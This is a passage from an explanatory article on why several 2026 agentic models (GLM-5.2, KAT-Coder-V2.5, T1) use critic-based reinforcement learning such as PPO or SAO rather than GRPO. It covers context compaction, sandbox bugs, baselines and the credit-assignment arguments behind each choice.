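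Closed laboratories publish too little about their algorithms to provide evidence for either side. They do have reason to care which algorithm they use. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, including reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

Training runs of this size have enough compute to average over many attempts. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 0.14 million GPU-hours, by Lambert's figures, while Beam, a model from Reflection AI, took about 7.1 million in October 2026 and learned from more than 100 million attempts. A method that needs more samples is more practical than it was in 2025, at least where generating a sample takes little compute.

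### GLM-5.2 and attempts in pieces

Critics have come back in training for agents, where each sample often takes a lot of compute. Z.ai switched from GRPO to a critic-based method for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains that the model's tasks ran so long that the team divided attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average.

The pieces come from context compaction. When an agent's history approaches the limit of what the model can read, the model writes a summary and continues from it. One attempt at a task may reach the trainer as two pieces and another as five, each starting from a different summary.

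In principle, GRPO can still handle attempts split into segments. A trainer could credit every token in all of an attempt's segments with the attempt's final reward minus the group's average reward. The proof about baselines still applies, provided the trainer sums over the tokens of all the segments instead of averaging within each one. But the group average estimates the chance of success at the start of the task, and it may be far off for a fifth segment that begins from a poor summary. A critic can adjust its estimate based on that summary.

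Using a critic does not fully solve the problem either. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains agents with PPO and rewards their summaries as well as their actions, which improved results on two benchmarks of software and terminal work. It links the critic's estimates across segments, but acknowledges that this only approximates credit assignment over the whole attempt.

Hou and colleagues, who developed SAO, the method Z.ai used, put more emphasis on the stale data that result from waiting for the slowest attempt in a group. They add that some environments allow only one attempt at each task, which makes groups impossible. They describe SAO as part of GLM-5.2's agent training, so the switch does not show that Z.ai found GRPO inadequate for a single unbroken chain of thought.

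Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while its predecessor, GLM-5.1, scored 62.0. These results don't show how much of the 19-point gain came from the critic, because GLM-5.2 also had a modified architecture and a context window five times as long as GLM-5's.

The next release, GLM-5.3, improved without a new algorithm. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, and scored 50% higher on Z.ai's internal coding benchmark. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai kept SAO and applied the recipe to a larger and more varied set of training environments.

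### KAT-Coder-V2.5

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, says that GRPO and similar methods assign credit coarsely and produce noisy gradients on long agent tasks, and gives three reasons for choosing PPO.

One problem is that a single attempt can be split into several samples. Kuaishou trains its coding agent inside real products such as Claude Code, which compress the history and hand parts of a task to sub-agents. Samples from one session then share an outcome but start from different contexts.

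A critic can also use information that the policy doesn't receive. Kuaishou's critic may receive test results, details of the code changes, later turns and the final pass-or-fail result. This goes further than the informed critics of Qi and Venkatraman and their colleagues. The proof about baselines does not cover a critic that receives the attempt's own result.

A more accurate critic of this kind is not necessarily a better one. If the critic learned to copy the final result, it would predict 1 throughout every successful attempt and 0 throughout every failure. The reward minus the prediction would then be zero in both cases, at any setting of λ, and the model would learn nothing from success or failure. Kuaishou's training reward rose steadily, so its critic evidently did not cancel the whole signal.

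The last reason is that PPO can penalise a single bad turn, such as a faulty tool call, without penalising the rest of the attempt. This reason does concern credit assignment, but it relies partly on extra rewards. Kuaishou deducts points for malformed tool calls and repeated text, and gives failed attempts partial reward for finding the right files or passing some of the tests. A critic-free method can also use rewards for individual turns, by crediting each turn only with the rewards that follow it, as Reinforce++ did in Super Mario Land.

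The report's account of a wrong diagnosis may be its most useful part for this dispute. While training the previous model, KAT-Coder-V2, the team often saw runs crash or improve very slowly. It blamed the reinforcement learning algorithm, tuned its settings and tried new variants. An audit then found that about 16% of early attempts contained at least one failure of the sandbox, the isolated computer on which the agent works. In the worst cases, one fault meant the agent received only empty replies for about 40 steps. Another bug corrupted the test results of 6% to 7% of samples.

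After repairs, the sandbox error rate fell below 2% and collapses became about ten times rarer. Anyone comparing two algorithms on the faulty system could easily have mistaken its errors for a weakness in one of the algorithms.

### T1's trial of GRPO

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tencent, goes further than Z.ai and Kuaishou by describing a trial of GRPO. T1 is a 122-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks at the command line, sometimes over more than 300 turns. Before committing to PPO, the team trained with GRPO using the same tasks, reward and number of processors.

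The GRPO run's training reward showed no trend, and it solved 46 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 at both points where the team tested it. The final PPO run started from a model that solved 49.4%:

| Training step | GRPO trial (%) | PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.7 | 56.2 |
| 20 | 51.7 | 55.1–57.3 |
| 30 to 60 | – | 55.1–57.3 |
| 70 | – | 61.8 |
| 110 | – | 64.0 |

PPO was also flat between steps 10 and 60, and most of its later improvement came after step 60. If the team had judged PPO by the same standard as GRPO, it might have given up on PPO too. PPO led at step 10, but only by four tasks, and Yang and colleagues say repeated tests of a single model can differ by about three tasks.

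PPO's critic also had a head start, because it had already trained for a full pass over another set of 14,601 tasks. At one attempt per task, that is as many attempts as 28 steps of the main run, and the team last tested GRPO after 20 steps.

An earlier PPO run, with an untrained critic and a pass-or-fail reward, raised the base model from 43.8% to 47.2% but never reached the 49.4% that imitation alone had achieved. In response, the team changed the tasks, the reward, the starting model and the critic's preparation, but kept PPO. GRPO benefited from the new tasks and reward, but the team gave its settings much less attention than PPO's.

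Yang and colleagues argue that GRPO failed because the model learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. That is a serious problem with a pass-or-fail reward, but T1's reward is the number of tests passed divided by 20. If four failed attempts at a task pass 0, 2, 2 and 3 tests, their rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.15, and the model can still learn from the differences. Groups with identical rewards should therefore have been rarer in this trial than Yang and colleagues suggest.

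GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have done more harm. The team wanted large gains on hard tasks to count for more than small gains on easy ones. If three attempts pass one test and the fourth passes two, GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of +1.73. It gives the same advantage if three attempts pass five tests and the fourth passes fifteen. Dr. GRPO would have made the second advantage ten times as large as the first, also without a critic.

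### Reasons that concern credit and reasons that do not

The arguments for using critics in these three models concern several different problems:

| Reason for using a critic | Model | Is it about credit within an attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts arrive in pieces with different beginnings | GLM-5.2, KAT-Coder-V2.5 | Partly, because each piece needs its own baseline |
| A group has to wait for its slowest member | GLM-5.2, T1 | No |
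| Repeated attempts leave room for fewer tasks in a batch | T1 | No |
| Groups with equal rewards teach nothing | T1 | No |
| A critic can use test results and other hidden information | KAT-Coder-V2.5 | Not necessarily, since it can also just improve the baseline |
| Uniform credit treats good and bad turns alike | KAT-Coder-V2.5, T1 | Yes |

The practical problems alone are severe enough to justify a critic. Each batch of T1's training attempts takes hundreds of hours of sandbox time. To avoid waiting for slow attempts, the system starts 560, keeps the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest. If those attempts came in groups of eight and the cancellations fell at random, about half the groups would lose a member. Training on single attempts avoids this but has a drawback, because the cancelled attempts tend to be at the hardest tasks.

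T1's settings also make it unlikely that its critic helped by finding individual mistakes. Yang and colleagues say that the critic distributes credit over the attempt, but they set λ to 1, so it supplies only a baseline. Hou and colleagues' published mathematics experiments with SAO used α = 1.5, which relies on the critic nearly as little. If GLM-5.2 was trained with similar settings, then the critics for two of the three models served mainly to estimate how well an attempt would go, which GRPO does with the group average.

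In preliminary runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues also found that a better critic did not by itself produce a better policy. Raising the critic's learning rate brought its explained variance above zero by step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks and tests were limiting training, since a critic can't reveal progress that the reward doesn't measure. Lambert similarly describes reinforcement learning in the largest runs as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput, with the learning signal coming mainly from the data.
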